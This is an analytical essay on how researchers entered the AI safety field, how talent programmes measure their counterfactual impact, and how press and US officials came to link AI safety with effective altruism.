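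Open Philanthropy was assessing its own grants, which gave it some reason to want favourable results. It also had a reason to want accurate ones, because it planned to use them in deciding what to fund next, and in 2020 it explicitly encouraged respondents to criticise. The greater difficulty for outsiders is that it published only the ten highest scorers on each measure, fearing that people would think worse of the others than the evidence justified. Readers therefore cannot find out which programmes cost a lot and influenced almost nobody.

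### What the surveys say about AI safety groups

Most of the influences respondents reported in 2020 probably dated from 2015 to 2018, before students had founded many AI safety groups. Those reported in 2023 came mainly from 2020 to 2022. Harvard's AI safety team started only in spring 2022, and the published table puts EA and AI university groups in a single row.

Respondents to the 2020 survey had typically heard of EA or related ideas two to four years before the advisers noticed them. With the same delay, a student who first met the subject at an AI safety club in 2022 would have come to the advisers' attention between 2024 and 2026. Most of the 82 people who named a university group in 2023 must therefore have meant an EA group or something like it. The 2023 survey is good evidence that student groups can influence careers, but it can hardly show whether AI safety groups do this better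 or worse than EA groups.

The low counts for AI training need the same caution. Redwood's bootcamps, MATS and the online course had 18 mentions between them, but all three were new, so their alumni had had little time to get jobs. The programmes had also been much smaller than EA's network of student groups.

AI safety groups did help some of the people in Bergal's more recent career histories. Adam Kaufman had long thought that superintelligence would be frightening, but did not expect anyone to build it in his lifetime. At Harvard he joined the AI safety team's reading group, where he made most of his close friends and came to think the problem was urgent. He met Buck Shlegeris at one of the group's retreats, did MATS at Redwood Research, and took time off from university to keep working there. He thinks he would have been "more depressed and confused" without the club.

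Max Nadeau, who now makes grants for technical AI safety research at Coefficient Giving, decided in high school that human-level AI was coming and that someone needed to make sure it went well. He did not know anyone was working on this until he met people in AI safety at Harvard. A workshop then led to a teaching job at one of Redwood's bootcamps. He stayed in the Bay Area for six weeks instead of the three days he had expected.

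Kaufman and Nadeau had both thought about the dangers of AI before they met any organisers, but they lacked other people who took the problem seriously and could tell them where to apply. Ryan Kidd was first interested in climate change and came to AI safety through the EA group at the University of Queensland. An AI safety group may be better at finding students like Kaufman and Nadeau, and an EA group at reaching students like Kidd, though three selected cases can only suggest this.

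Bergal's impression is that many more people entered through EA before 2023, while newcomers now often discover AI safety directly. Applications to Kairos's programmes have grown recently, and many applicants said that news about AI had prompted them, which fits her impression. Nobody has published a newer survey that would show how large the change has been.

### Evidence from outside the funder

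The closest thing to an independent survey comes from AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research. In 2024 it surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and about 250 people in EA who did not do technical alignment work. It asked about personality, moral values, politics and views on research, but was not trying to learn how people had entered the field. Because the EA sample excluded alignment researchers, differences between the two samples do not show how many researchers belong to EA.

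The field was changing quickly. Only about 40 per cent of the researchers in AE Studio's survey had been involved for two years or more, so most had arrived at about the time AI safety groups began to spread. They are unlikely to have resembled Open Philanthropy's 2020 respondents, most of whom had first heard of these ideas by about 2015.

But the sample has its own bias. AE Studio recruited nearly everyone through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, which researchers without ties to either community were unlikely to read. It also gave $40 to charity for each eligible response. One respondent, who was not sure he counted as an alignment researcher, later wrote that the donation had strongly motivated him to take part. He said he had heard about the survey through AI Safety Camp, which was having trouble raising money.

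Apparently in about 2022, an interviewer for Nonlinear, an organisation that supports AI safety projects, asked eleven researchers more directly about their careers and how they entered the field. All of them knew of EA or the rationalist community, and most were active in one or the other. Three mentioned *Superintelligence* as particularly important in their decision, and three mentioned 80,000 Hours. The interviewer warned that the researchers were not a random sample.

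Researchers' present ties to EA are a poor guide to how they came to AI safety. Stephen Casper was interested in EA in high school, joined the EA club at university and changed his studies after reading *Superintelligence*. Vael Gates began a doctorate in neuroscience at Berkeley, where an interest in computer models of thought led Gates to an AI safety research centre, which introduced Gates to EA. Ondrej Bajgar became convinced that AI mattered after reading a popular blog, took a job in machine learning at IBM, and grew worried at conferences that hardly anyone was considering the long-term effects. A survey that asked only whether researchers had links with EA might have counted all three the same way.

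By 2026 many researchers were entering the field through programmes that had barely existed at the time of these interviews. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring and training, concludes that research fellowships now seem to be the default route for researchers. It forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete one in 2026, more than six times the number who answered Open Philanthropy's survey in 2023. Generalists have few such programmes, and according to the review, their most promising way in is through personal connections.

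A fellowship is usually a late step, however. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, and those who get in first learned about AI safety elsewhere, perhaps from a student group, a video or the news. The fellowships could ask every applicant where they first encountered AI safety and whether they were involved in EA at the time. The answers would cover thousands of people, including rejected applicants, whom Open Philanthropy's surveys were not designed to reach.

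## How much of the workforce would have come anyway?

The number of people working in AI safety is roughly known, and programmes publish figures for the people they helped, but it is unknown how many of those people would have entered the field without help. Someone who joined a student group in 2022 might otherwise have found the field a year later through the news, so even a full record of how each researcher reached AI safety would not show how many owe their careers to recruiting.

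### The size of the field

The most detailed recent count, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), estimates that about 600 full-time-equivalent staff work in technical AI safety and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The same author's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100, so the field appears to have nearly tripled in three years.

It probably grew more slowly than that. Nearly 300 of the non-technical staff work at organisations founded in 2022 or earlier, and the 2022 estimate may have left out many of them. *Safety Research & Resources*, a web page that draws on the count, puts growth in non-technical work at about 30 per cent a year, which implies roughly 230 people in 2022 instead of 100. Using that figure, the whole field about doubled.

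The author searched for organisations with Google and an AI research tool, then estimated their staff from their websites. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley objected that this method counts people at AI safety organisations but leaves out academics who do the same work without the label. The list gave his own centre 10 technical staff, but he put the number at about 18. Other entries are too high. An employee of a Cambridge research centre, which was listed with 25 staff, thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant.

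The largest gap is at the AI companies. The list has about 105 safety and governance staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson made her own estimate in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (March 2026). According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, she found roughly 373 people working full-time on safety at those three companies and xAI, about 200 of them at OpenAI. Using her figure would raise the total to nearly 1,400. Wider definitions give much larger numbers. 80,000 Hours' estimate, quoted in *Safety Research & Resources*, is several thousand and includes researchers at the companies and in universities.

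Publications suggest that many of these people work outside the organisations on the list. *Whose Safety?* (2026) classified papers accepted at major AI conferences and found 34 on AI safety in 2020, 160 in 2023 and 1,282 in 2025. The number of papers rose eightfold in the last two years of that period, while technical staff at the listed organisations grew by about 21 per cent a year. Some of the rise may be due to authors publishing more or relabelling work they were already doing. But the existing organisations could hardly have produced all the new papers, and many probably came from machine learning researchers who never took a safety course.

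### What programmes say they supplied

Several programmes have published counts of the people they helped into the field. The main figures come from Kairos's funding announcement, a MATS recruitment post and BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact*. AI Safety Camp commissioned an assessment from the research firm Arb (Holton and Yagudin 2024).

| Programme | Result | Method |
|---|---|---|
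| Kairos | About 80 people in full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations | An AI agent searched for past participants, and staff checked each match |
| MATS | About 80 per cent of alumni working in AI safety or security, after 446 fellows | The post gives none |
| BlueDot Impact, 2022 course | 123 of 342 people working roughly full-time on AI safety by 2024 | Staff searched online profiles and sent a survey |
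| AI Safety Camp, three rounds | 21 of 101 people with a first publication on AI or AI safety after the camp | Outside assessors checked publication records |

These programmes counted different outcomes. Kairos counted only jobs at organisations whose aims it shared, while AI Safety Camp accepted a single paper. Timing and definitions also affect the results within one programme. Of the 36 scholars who stayed on for extra months after one MATS round, 61 per cent were working full-time on AI safety within five months. Another 22 per cent were doing some related work, and counting them would raise the figure to 83 per cent.

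Missing survey answers can matter even more. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 78 per cent of respondents were doing alignment work, but only 72 people, or 46 per cent of alumni, had replied. The true share could be anywhere from 36 per cent, if none of the other alumni were doing such work, to 90 per cent, if all of them were. People who have found the job they wanted are probably more willing to answer, so the true share is likely below 78 per cent.

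A newer survey of 123 alumni is harder to use. MATS (2026) warns that successful alumni were more likely to respond, and its summary does not match its table. According to the summary, 50 to 80 per cent or more of respondents were at AI safety organisations, but the table shows at least 83 per cent in every cohort.

Adding the programmes' totals counts some people twice. Eighty per cent of 446 MATS fellows is about 357 people, and adding Kairos's 80 and BlueDot's 123 gives 560, or half of everyone in the 2025 count. But MATS recruited its first intake from the Cambridge course that became BlueDot's, and Kairos runs SPAR, whose participants often apply to MATS. Ryan Kidd took the Cambridge course and then the MATS pilot, so both programmes could count him. Of 647 people who had done at least one of nine later-stage fellowships, 139 had done more than one.

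Removing duplicate names would not entirely fix this. Suppose a student needed a course to discover the field, SPAR to get a first project and MATS to get a job. Each programme could truthfully say that the student would not have entered the field without it. Adding up their claims would give three people, when the field had gained only one.

Fellowship places have also grown faster than jobs. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people are forecast to complete research fellowships in 2026, about twice the entire staff counted in 2025. Some of these fellows will be on their second fellowship, and many will presumably return to university or take jobs elsewhere.

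### Calculating the difference a programme makes

A programme's counterfactual contribution is the work that would not have happened without it. Some people would never have entered the field, and the programme can claim all their years of work. Others would have entered later, and it can claim only the time they saved. The calculation is:

*added years = N × s × T + N × (1 − s) × d*

*N* is the number of people the programme helped, and *s* is the share who would never have entered the field otherwise. *T* is the number of years each person works in the field, and *d* is the number of years the others saved. The numbers below are only illustrative.

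| | Low assumption | High assumption |
|---|---|---|
| People helped | 100 | 100 |
| Share who would never have entered | 10% | 50% |
| Their work, at 10 years each | 100 years | 500 years |
| Time saved by each of the others | 3 months | 1 year |
| Total time saved | 23 years | 50 years |
| Added years | 123 | 550 |

Both programmes would report the same 100 placements, or 1,000 years of work, but one would have added more than four times as much as the other. The same uncertainty applies to the whole field. If programmes supplied 500 different people in today's workforce, then 50 of them would not be in it without the programmes under the low assumption, and 250 under the high one.

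BlueDot is one of the few organisations that have tried to separate these groups. When its 2022 course began, 18 of the 342 participants were already working on AI safety. Another 105 had entered the field by 2024, and 85 of them had written in their applications that they wanted to. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plan, and BlueDot thought most of them would not have entered without the course. That makes *s* about 19 per cent. If each of the 20 works for ten years and the course saved each of the other 85 six months, it added about 243 years of work out of a possible 1,050. The course cost roughly £440 per student, or about £7,500 for each of the 20.

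BlueDot's estimate relies on what applicants said they intended, and many students change their minds, so it could be wrong about either group. ChatGPT came out later in 2022 and may have interested some of the 20 without any course. Some of the 85 might never have acted on their plans.

Holton and Yagudin's estimates of how many researchers AI Safety Camp produced vary widely with the assumptions used. If the camp caused all 21 first publications, about 21 per cent of participants became researchers because of it. After removing people with earlier research experience in AI or related fields, they found eight who had plausibly changed direction, or 8 per cent. In a separate survey, four people called the camp pivotal, a rate of 1.6 per cent if it affected nobody who failed to answer. Holton and Yagudin settled on 5 to 10 per cent, at a cost of about $12,000 to $30,000 per researcher. Arb's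 directors had attended the camp, though Holton carried out the investigation independently.

The years saved matter more if little time remains before AGI. If each person has only three years of work left, the low assumption gives 30 years from people who would never have entered and 23 from people who would have entered later. Time saved is then more than two-fifths of the total, compared with less than a fifth if each person has ten years left. This supports Kidd's defence of MATS, which he says exists mainly to get talented people into AI safety quickly. One of Asya Bergal's colleagues thought they would "probably" have found AI governance anyway, but that a grant and a fellowship had made them useful much sooner.

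MATS alumni gave mixed evidence on whether they would have entered AI safety without the programme. Thirty per cent said they would have joined MATS without any stipend. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist, argued in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* that people this motivated were the most likely to enter the field unaided. That is plausible, but a motivated person may still need a mentor, and 72 per cent of alumni called mentorship the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value.

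### Whether someone else would have taken the job

The calculation assumes that each new recruit adds a worker. If an AI safety organisation has one vacancy and ten good applicants, helping one of them get the job may not increase the number of people working in the field. In MATS's newer survey, 30 alumni credited the programme with strengthening their résumé and 21 with a mentor's reference. Both help a person compete for a job, even if the employer could easily have filled it with someone else.

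Thomas-Walters thought this problem was probably worst for junior researchers, who far outnumber experienced managers and mentors in the field. She suggested asking employers, when they hire someone, who else they considered and what they would have done without that person. Programmes that screen applicants well also save employers time, which has some value even when the number of workers stays the same.

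New organisations add to the workforce by creating jobs. Marius Hobbhahn told MATS that "Apollo Research would counterfactually not exist without MATS", and Apollo had 19 staff in the 2025 count. MATS could reasonably claim credit for more people than Hobbhahn himself, but not for all 19, since many of them would probably have found safety jobs elsewhere. The founders of Timaeus were more cautious, and thought something like their research programme would probably have appeared anyway, more than a year later.

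All of this treats an added year of work as a benefit, which people who think recruits speed up AI development would dispute.

### Interest from outside

The share of people who need a programme to discover AI safety has probably fallen since 2022, because ChatGPT and constant news about AI have introduced the subject to far more people than any group could reach.

Applications suggest that this is still happening. SPAR's rose most sharply, from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) reports 1,296 applications for the program's ninth cohort and 2,210 for its tenth, in summer 2026. MATS centralised its application review that year, which may explain some of the increase. The Lateral workshop for experienced professionals drew more than 700 applications for its first cohort. Its organiser Jacob wrote in *Lateral Workshop applications*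 that the workshop had turned away some top candidates for lack of room.

People who apply because of the news were interested before the programme did anything for them, but interest alone does not get them a job. With so many people competing for mentors, some may need a fellowship more than they would have in 2022, because employers have come to expect one. The share of people who would never have become interested without a programme has very likely fallen, while the share who could not have found work without help may have risen. The objection that people would have come anyway therefore applies more to programmes that introduce beginners to the subject than to those that train people who already want to join.

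The extra applicants could also make good selection more valuable. With 500 places, SPAR would accept about one in five of 2,400 applicants but one in twelve of 6,000. If the number of excellent applicants grows too, as Kairos believes it has, a programme that can recognise them will train a stronger group at the same cost. MATS now uses a language model to screen out weak applications and grade the rest. In summer 2026, MATS passed about 600 applicants to mentors and made about 120 offers.

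Nobody knows how well such methods work. In *Getting good people retrospective*, BlueDot Impact (2024) checked what a few rejected applicants were doing and concluded that it probably should have accepted them. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior colleagues on a ten-point scale and, on looking again, often changed the rating by more than a point. The two who did best had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

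### Better ways to measure it

These errors in selection make a useful study possible. If a programme scores its applicants and accepts those above a line, people just above it are much like people just below it, so the programme probably caused any later difference between their careers. Statisticians call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. Thomas-Walters wants programmes to use their old application scores and look up who was working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. Most of this career information is on LinkedIn, so the study needs no new survey, though programmes would need consent or another legal basis for using the data.

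Small cohorts are the main difficulty in comparing accepted applicants with those narrowly rejected. If 60 per cent of the accepted group and 50 per cent of the rejected group ended up in the field, a study would need nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. MATS had about 60 scholars in a typical earlier round and LASR Labs has 12 to 16, so programmes would have to combine their records. Another difficulty is that many rejected applicants join other programmes, so the comparison would show what MATS adds over the next-best fellowship and understate the effect of fellowships as a whole.

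It would also provide little evidence about the strongest participants. An organiser at ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, said that the three best people in a group of 15 often matter more than the other 12 together, and that those three are never near the cutoff. Thomas-Walters replied that such people are the most likely to enter the field without help. That is reasonable, but nobody has tested it, and the founders of Apollo and Timaeus seem to be at least partial exceptions.

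A commenter proposed a lottery among the best applicants to one MATS round, which would give stronger evidence. Kidd objected that mentors volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, that the results would take 6 to 18 months, and that with AGI perhaps a few years away "every MATS cohort counts". Thomas-Walters pointed out that these objections do not apply to a study of past applicants, since it would not change who gets in.

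Simply comparing universities with and without student groups would mislead, because groups start where students are already interested. It helps to compare universities whose groups started at different times. Suppose a university sends two graduates a year into AI safety before its group opens and six a year afterwards, while a similar university whose group opens later goes from two to four over the same period. News and a growing job market probably account for two of the first university's four extra graduates, and its group for the other two. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative could collect unusually good evidence of this kind if it chose at random which of its 36 priority universities to approach first.

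Researchers can also use unplanned cancellations to estimate an event's effect. In 2012 a hurricane forced the American Political Science Association to cancel its annual meeting. De Leon and McQuillin (2020), in *The role of conferences on the pathway to academic impact*, used the cancellation to estimate the effect of presenting a paper there. They found that presenting a paper raised its chance of being cited within four years by five percentage points.

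The nearest example from EA is a study of the 2023 EAGx conference in Australia. Fodor and Tidmarsh (2024) surveyed attendees and non-attendees before the event and six months later. They asked both groups about their friends in EA, their priorities and their recent job applications, and compared the changes, whereas conference surveys usually ask attendees how much they benefited. The only significant difference was in donations, and they thought this reflected the time of year when people give.

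The study's result is a reason not to rely on enthusiastic feedback, but it does not show that conferences achieve nothing. Only 78 people took part, and the attendees already had many more friends in EA than the comparison group. If a conference greatly changes a few careers and no others, a study of this size could easily miss the effect.

None of the 17 AI safety programmes that Thomas-Walters audited has published a comparison of this kind, and only two give the response rate behind their claims. Kidd said that Coefficient Giving had examined MATS's results in detail several times but had not released the work. He supported having outside evaluators but doubted that they would know enough about AI safety to do better. Kairos hopes that Talent Commons, its shared database, will eventually help programmes track their effects. After the audit, ML4Good published its own assessment, including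 its response rate and full costs, and it intends to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

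## How did the public identity of AI safety change?

In 2021 few people outside AI safety had a clear picture of the field. They were most likely to encounter it as one item on a list of threats to humanity, as in the Stanford student newspaper's 2020 coverage of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. The field's history also made it look like futurism. According to Campos and Schiff, its early culture owed much to transhumanism, a movement that welcomes a "post-human" future. The Singularity Institute was founded in 2000 to speed up the arrival of AGI and started working on the dangers only in 2005. The field was also visibly tied to EA, since the Open Philanthropy team that paid for much of the recruiting had "Longtermist EA" in its name until 2023.

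By the end of 2023, American reporters were describing AI safety as the project of a rich EA network. By 2026, governments and the largest AI companies had their own safety researchers, and many of the field's newer organisations did not mention EA. American officials still used the words "effective altruism" to attack AI safety.

### How reporters joined AI safety to EA

FTX's collapse made EA notorious for its association with fraud. News coverage of EA began to include AI safety about a year later, when Congress was considering AI laws and reporters asked who was advising lawmakers.

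In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" the year before. The three senators leading work on AI legislation with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. The article described EA as a movement "made famous by disgraced FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried".

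Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that a focus on extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and privacy. She also feared that licences for advanced AI, which several people in the network favoured, would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from smaller rivals. Open Philanthropy had ties to both companies. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Dustin Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, whose president was married to Open Philanthropy's former chief executive. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, replied that the OpenAI grant was for safety work and bought no shares, and that the rules would cost the richest companies most. Moskovitz promised any profit from Anthropic to his philanthropy.

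Other reporters went looking for more connections. One at VentureBeat read the Politico article, sighed, and started searching the EA Forum.

A month later OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the company rehired him within five days. Fortune (2023) connected Altman with Bankman-Fried through EA, noting that at least two directors, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, had ties to the movement. In the Wall Street Journal, McMillan and Seetharaman (2023) described EA as a source of division among staff and executives at AI companies. The head of Cohere, another AI company, criticized the movement's "self righteousness" in a message to his staff, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Firm Cohere CEO Slams Effective Altruism After OpenAI Drama* (2023).

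OpenAI tried to disown the effective altruist label, with its spokesman saying, "None of our board members are effective altruists." The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI's Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* reported that McCauley sat on the British board of the Centre for Effective Altruism with William MacAskill. The flat denial was hard to believe of McCauley, who helped govern EA's central organisation, though people can serve on such a board and still dislike the label.

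The directors had ties to EA, but there is much less evidence that EA caused the dismissal. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the decision. According to OpenAI's summary, it found a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board, and concluded that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not led to the dismissal. OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion, but Toner's account is similar. She said the directors were already seriously discussing whether to fire Altman when he lied to some of them to try to get her removed (Fortune, 2024). He was angry about a paper she had co-written that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's.

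The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *OpenAI #12* that Altman's allies had largely invented the EA explanation and used the movement's bad press to spread it. But he thought concern about AI safety helped explain why Altman wanted directors gone. His account seems about right. A disagreement over safety made the quarrel worse, but the board could have lost trust in its chief executive without EA's influence.

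### New sponsors and new organisations

Concern about extinction had meanwhile gained supporters who could not easily be dismissed as an EA faction. In May 2023, leading scientists and company heads signed the statement on extinction organised by the Center for AI Safety. Politico noted that the center had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in late 2022. The grant helps explain how the center had the staff to collect signatures, but it hardly explains why the head of Google DeepMind signed.

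Governments then set up AI safety institutes, starting with Britain and the United States. Campos and Schiff treat the American institute as a sign that ideas from the field's earliest organisations had reached official policy. A civil servant could now work on the dangers of AI without joining anything connected to EA. But Politico reported in 2023 that researchers affiliated with EA largely dominated Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI.

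New policy groups without "effective altruism" in their names also appeared in Washington. In *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, Matsakis (2023) looked into three of them for the news site Semafor.

| Organisation | Link to EA | Money in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Co-founder Eric Gastfriend had co-founded an EA student group at Harvard | Gastfriend's own |
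| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Funded by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in EA | Originally from Open Philanthropy |
| Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute | Founder Daniel Colson had co-directed a project to start EA groups at every college | Anonymous donors in technology and finance |

Colson had recently tried to distance himself from EA, but Matsakis thought such groups still belonged to one ideological tradition despite their disagreements. Her evidence is good on where the founders came from but weaker on who controlled the groups, since Gastfriend said he was paying for everything himself and Colson's donors were unknown.

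Researchers who study AI safety now define the field broadly. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares research on AI safety with research on AI ethics. Ethics researchers have two large conferences, but AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had to decide whose papers to count. They added papers from 35 organisations and some individual researchers to an earlier collection, for a total of 1,780. The organisations include Redwood Research and the Future of Humanity Institute, but also Meta, Google Research, a laboratory at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the British government's institute. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call it an oversimplification to say that everyone in AI safety is committed to strong longtermism.

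### Why Open Philanthropy changed its name

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. A White House adviser had attacked it by name about a week before, but the decision to rename it was much older. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), its leaders debated a new name in February and then hired a naming agency. Staff saw the result at a retreat in October.

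The main reason Open Philanthropy gave was that it no longer worked almost entirely for Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. A dozen partners had put more than $125 million into its fund against lead poisoning, and another fund, for economic growth, had over $120 million. Outsiders still thought Open Philanthropy was another name for the couple's foundation. Tuna later said in an interview published by Stanford PACS (2026), a university centre for the study of philanthropy, that other donors had supplied over $200 million in 2025.

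It also said that people confused it with better-known organisations, and that "open" no longer described it well. In its early years it had published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, and had even written publicly about the possible drawbacks of new employees, but it found this impractical as it grew. The new name combines "co", for collaboration, with "efficient", for its interest in cost-effectiveness.

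EA's reputation is not among these reasons. It may have played some part, since two years of hostile coverage had made the name "Open Philanthropy" familiar to critics of AI safety. But an organisation trying to distance itself from EA would probably have changed more. This one still chooses causes by EA's method, and it said that its relationship with the movement had not changed.

### Attacks from Washington

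In October 2025 Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, complained about an "AI safety industrial complex". He said the EA and AI safety lobby was angry because it had lost influence, and accused safety groups of using California to impose AI laws on the whole country. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Krishnan was supporting David Sacks, President Trump's chief adviser on AI. Sacks had accused Anthropic of frightening people to get rules that suited it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded by agreeing with Vice President JD Vance that AI policy should encourage helpful uses and limit harmful ones.

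*White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) summarises Sacks's complaint about Anthropic as a claim that talk of AI safety was the company's commercial tactic, and this complaint did not depend on EA.

In November Sacks said that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of EA billionaires had spent $1 billion turning Americans against AI, according to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology and culture and had mapped hundreds of groups worried about AI. She traced much of their money to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Sacks also cited a poll in which 83 per cent of people in China, but only 39 per cent in the United States, thought that AI would do more good than harm.

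The poll cannot show what caused the difference. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, replied that most people fear cheating, bias and job losses, not the dangers the billionaires talk about. Any campaign about extinction that EA's donors had paid for had apparently not persuaded most people to fear it. Weiss-Blatt has a better case on funding, because a few donors did supply a great deal of the money. That does not show that the groups act together, and Adelstein thought the field was much more fragmented than she did.

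In reply to Fortune, Open Philanthropy's spokesman praised technological progress, said that leaders "across the political spectrum" saw risks in AI, and described the organization's grants as "thoughtful nonpartisan work", but did not defend EA.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used the label again in February 2026, after Anthropic refused to give the military unrestricted use of its models. An EA Forum post titled *Department of War* reproduces his statement, in which he accused the company of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'". Common Dreams reported that he called Anthropic's terms of service "defective altruism" and ordered the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk.

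Anthropic had wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Many people who have never heard of EA would want the same assurances. By this point, "effective altruism" was a general insult for a company that set limits on its product.

### What the public knows about EA

Most Americans do not know what EA is, so they could not have followed these attacks as an argument about it. Rethink Priorities has measured awareness of EA several times. *How many people have heard of effective altruism?* reports its first survey, of 6,130 people, which began before FTX's collapse. *Pulse 2024* covered 4,890 adults, and the 2025 Pulse survey covered about 5,600.

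Asking people whether they have heard of EA gives much too high an estimate of how many know of it. In the two Pulse surveys, 8 per cent also claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up. Rethink Priorities therefore asks people to explain EA in their own words and judges the answers by a loose and a strict standard.

| Survey of US adults | Claimed to have heard of EA | Passed the loose standard | Passed the strict standard |
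|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 19% | Not given | 2.6% |
| October 2023 | 16% | 3% | About 1% |
| July–September 2024 | 12% | 1–2% | Under 1% |
| February–April 2025 | 12% | 1–2% | About 1% |

The checks may have differed between surveys, so the apparent fall since 2022 may not be real. But there is no sign that FTX's failure, the Politico article or the fight over OpenAI made EA widely known. In 2025, only 4 per cent of adults claimed to have heard of Open Philanthropy and about 1 per cent of 80,000 Hours, compared with 62 per cent for OpenAI.

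The figures on FTX are less certain. Kuhan Jeyapragasan wrote in June 2023 that only 20 per cent of people who had heard of EA had heard of FTX, and attributed the figure to Rethink Priorities. That figure does not appear in *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, which summarised Rethink Priorities' surveys the same month. The summary reports how many people mentioned FTX without prompting, not how many had heard of it. About 1 per cent of Americans who were aware of EA mentioned FTX, as did 13 of 233 university students who had come across EA.

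*Pulse 2024* suggests a stronger association between EA and FTX among people who really know what EA is. Only 39 respondents met the strict standard, and nine of them (about 23 per cent) mentioned FTX when they explained EA. This share is somewhat inflated because anyone who connected EA with FTX passed automatically. All nine had a negative opinion of EA, and they made up more than half of the people who did.

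The 20 per cent figure cannot be updated directly because the 2025 survey did not report how many of the people who knew of EA had also heard of FTX. Among all adults, 16 per cent claimed to know of FTX and 20 per cent claimed to know of Bankman-Fried, both slightly lower than in 2024. Under the strict standard, people who knew of both EA and FTX gave EA an average rating of 4.4, compared with 5.6 among those who knew only of EA. Still, 65 to 70 per cent of those who knew of EA viewed it favourably.

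Rethink Priorities also read a short description of EA to people who had not heard of it. In 2025, 57 per cent reacted favourably and 7 per cent unfavourably, down from 64 and 9 per cent in 2024. Approval fell most among Republicans, older people and those with less education. These results predate the attacks by Sacks and Hegseth, and nobody has published a later survey that would show their effect.

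National surveys also provide little information about the people whose opinions matter most to AI safety organisations. Awareness of EA may average over 10 per cent at elite American universities and is presumably higher still among congressional staff who work on AI. The summary includes secondhand reports that FTX caused unusual alarm among people in policy, but no data on them.

The damage was clearest inside EA. In a December 2022 survey of its members, over 30 per cent said they had substantially lost trust in its leaders or public figures, and 38 per cent said they were less likely to associate with the movement. Organisers who dropped the EA name may have been reacting more to their own and their friends' embarrassment than to public opinion.

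### Concealment, or an accurate label?

Some critics see the missing EA name as a disguise. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, told Politico that paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to mask their ties to Open Philanthropy, EA or the AI companies. He asked readers to imagine a pro-Israel lobbying group paying for foreign policy staff through a seemingly independent foundation.

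Politico found some support for this. In August 2022, an Open Philanthropy document said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. By 2023, Horizon's fellowship page no longer contained those words. Jeff Alstott, a researcher at the think tank RAND, which Open Philanthropy also funded, had circulated a plan for licensing advanced AI and asked people to keep it and his name off the public internet. RAND explained that the plan was unfinished.

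Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that it did not select fellows for their belief in long-term AI risks or send them to particular offices. The 2022 document also told candidates that they need not share any particular worldview. A few days later, Lazzaro (2023) retold the story in Fortune and described Open Philanthropy as "covertly" wielding influence. That word was too strong, because Politico had taken much of its evidence from Horizon's and Open Philanthropy's own websites.

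But Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later reported that Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. Critics have better reason to complain about his silence on funding than about what Horizon's name leaves out.

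People in AI safety also reply that most participants never held EA views, so the EA label would misdescribe them. This is very likely true of many who arrived after ChatGPT, and Jeyapragasan suspected something similar in 2023. But no representative survey has tested the claim for the whole field, and the older researchers who have been interviewed often had ties to EA.

The reply also concerns participants, while the charge is mostly about funders. An organisation that depends on Coefficient Giving's grants has a funder to disclose, whatever its staff believe, even if the students in its reading groups joined because they find neural networks interesting and have no EA views to disclose. BlueDot Impact, for example, could mention the Cambridge EA group in its account of its own history without asking students to care about EA.

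Dropping the effective altruism name probably changed who took part, at least on campuses, as organisers at Stanford and MIT had found. Outside universities, the news and the growth of the AI industry would have brought in many new people under any name.

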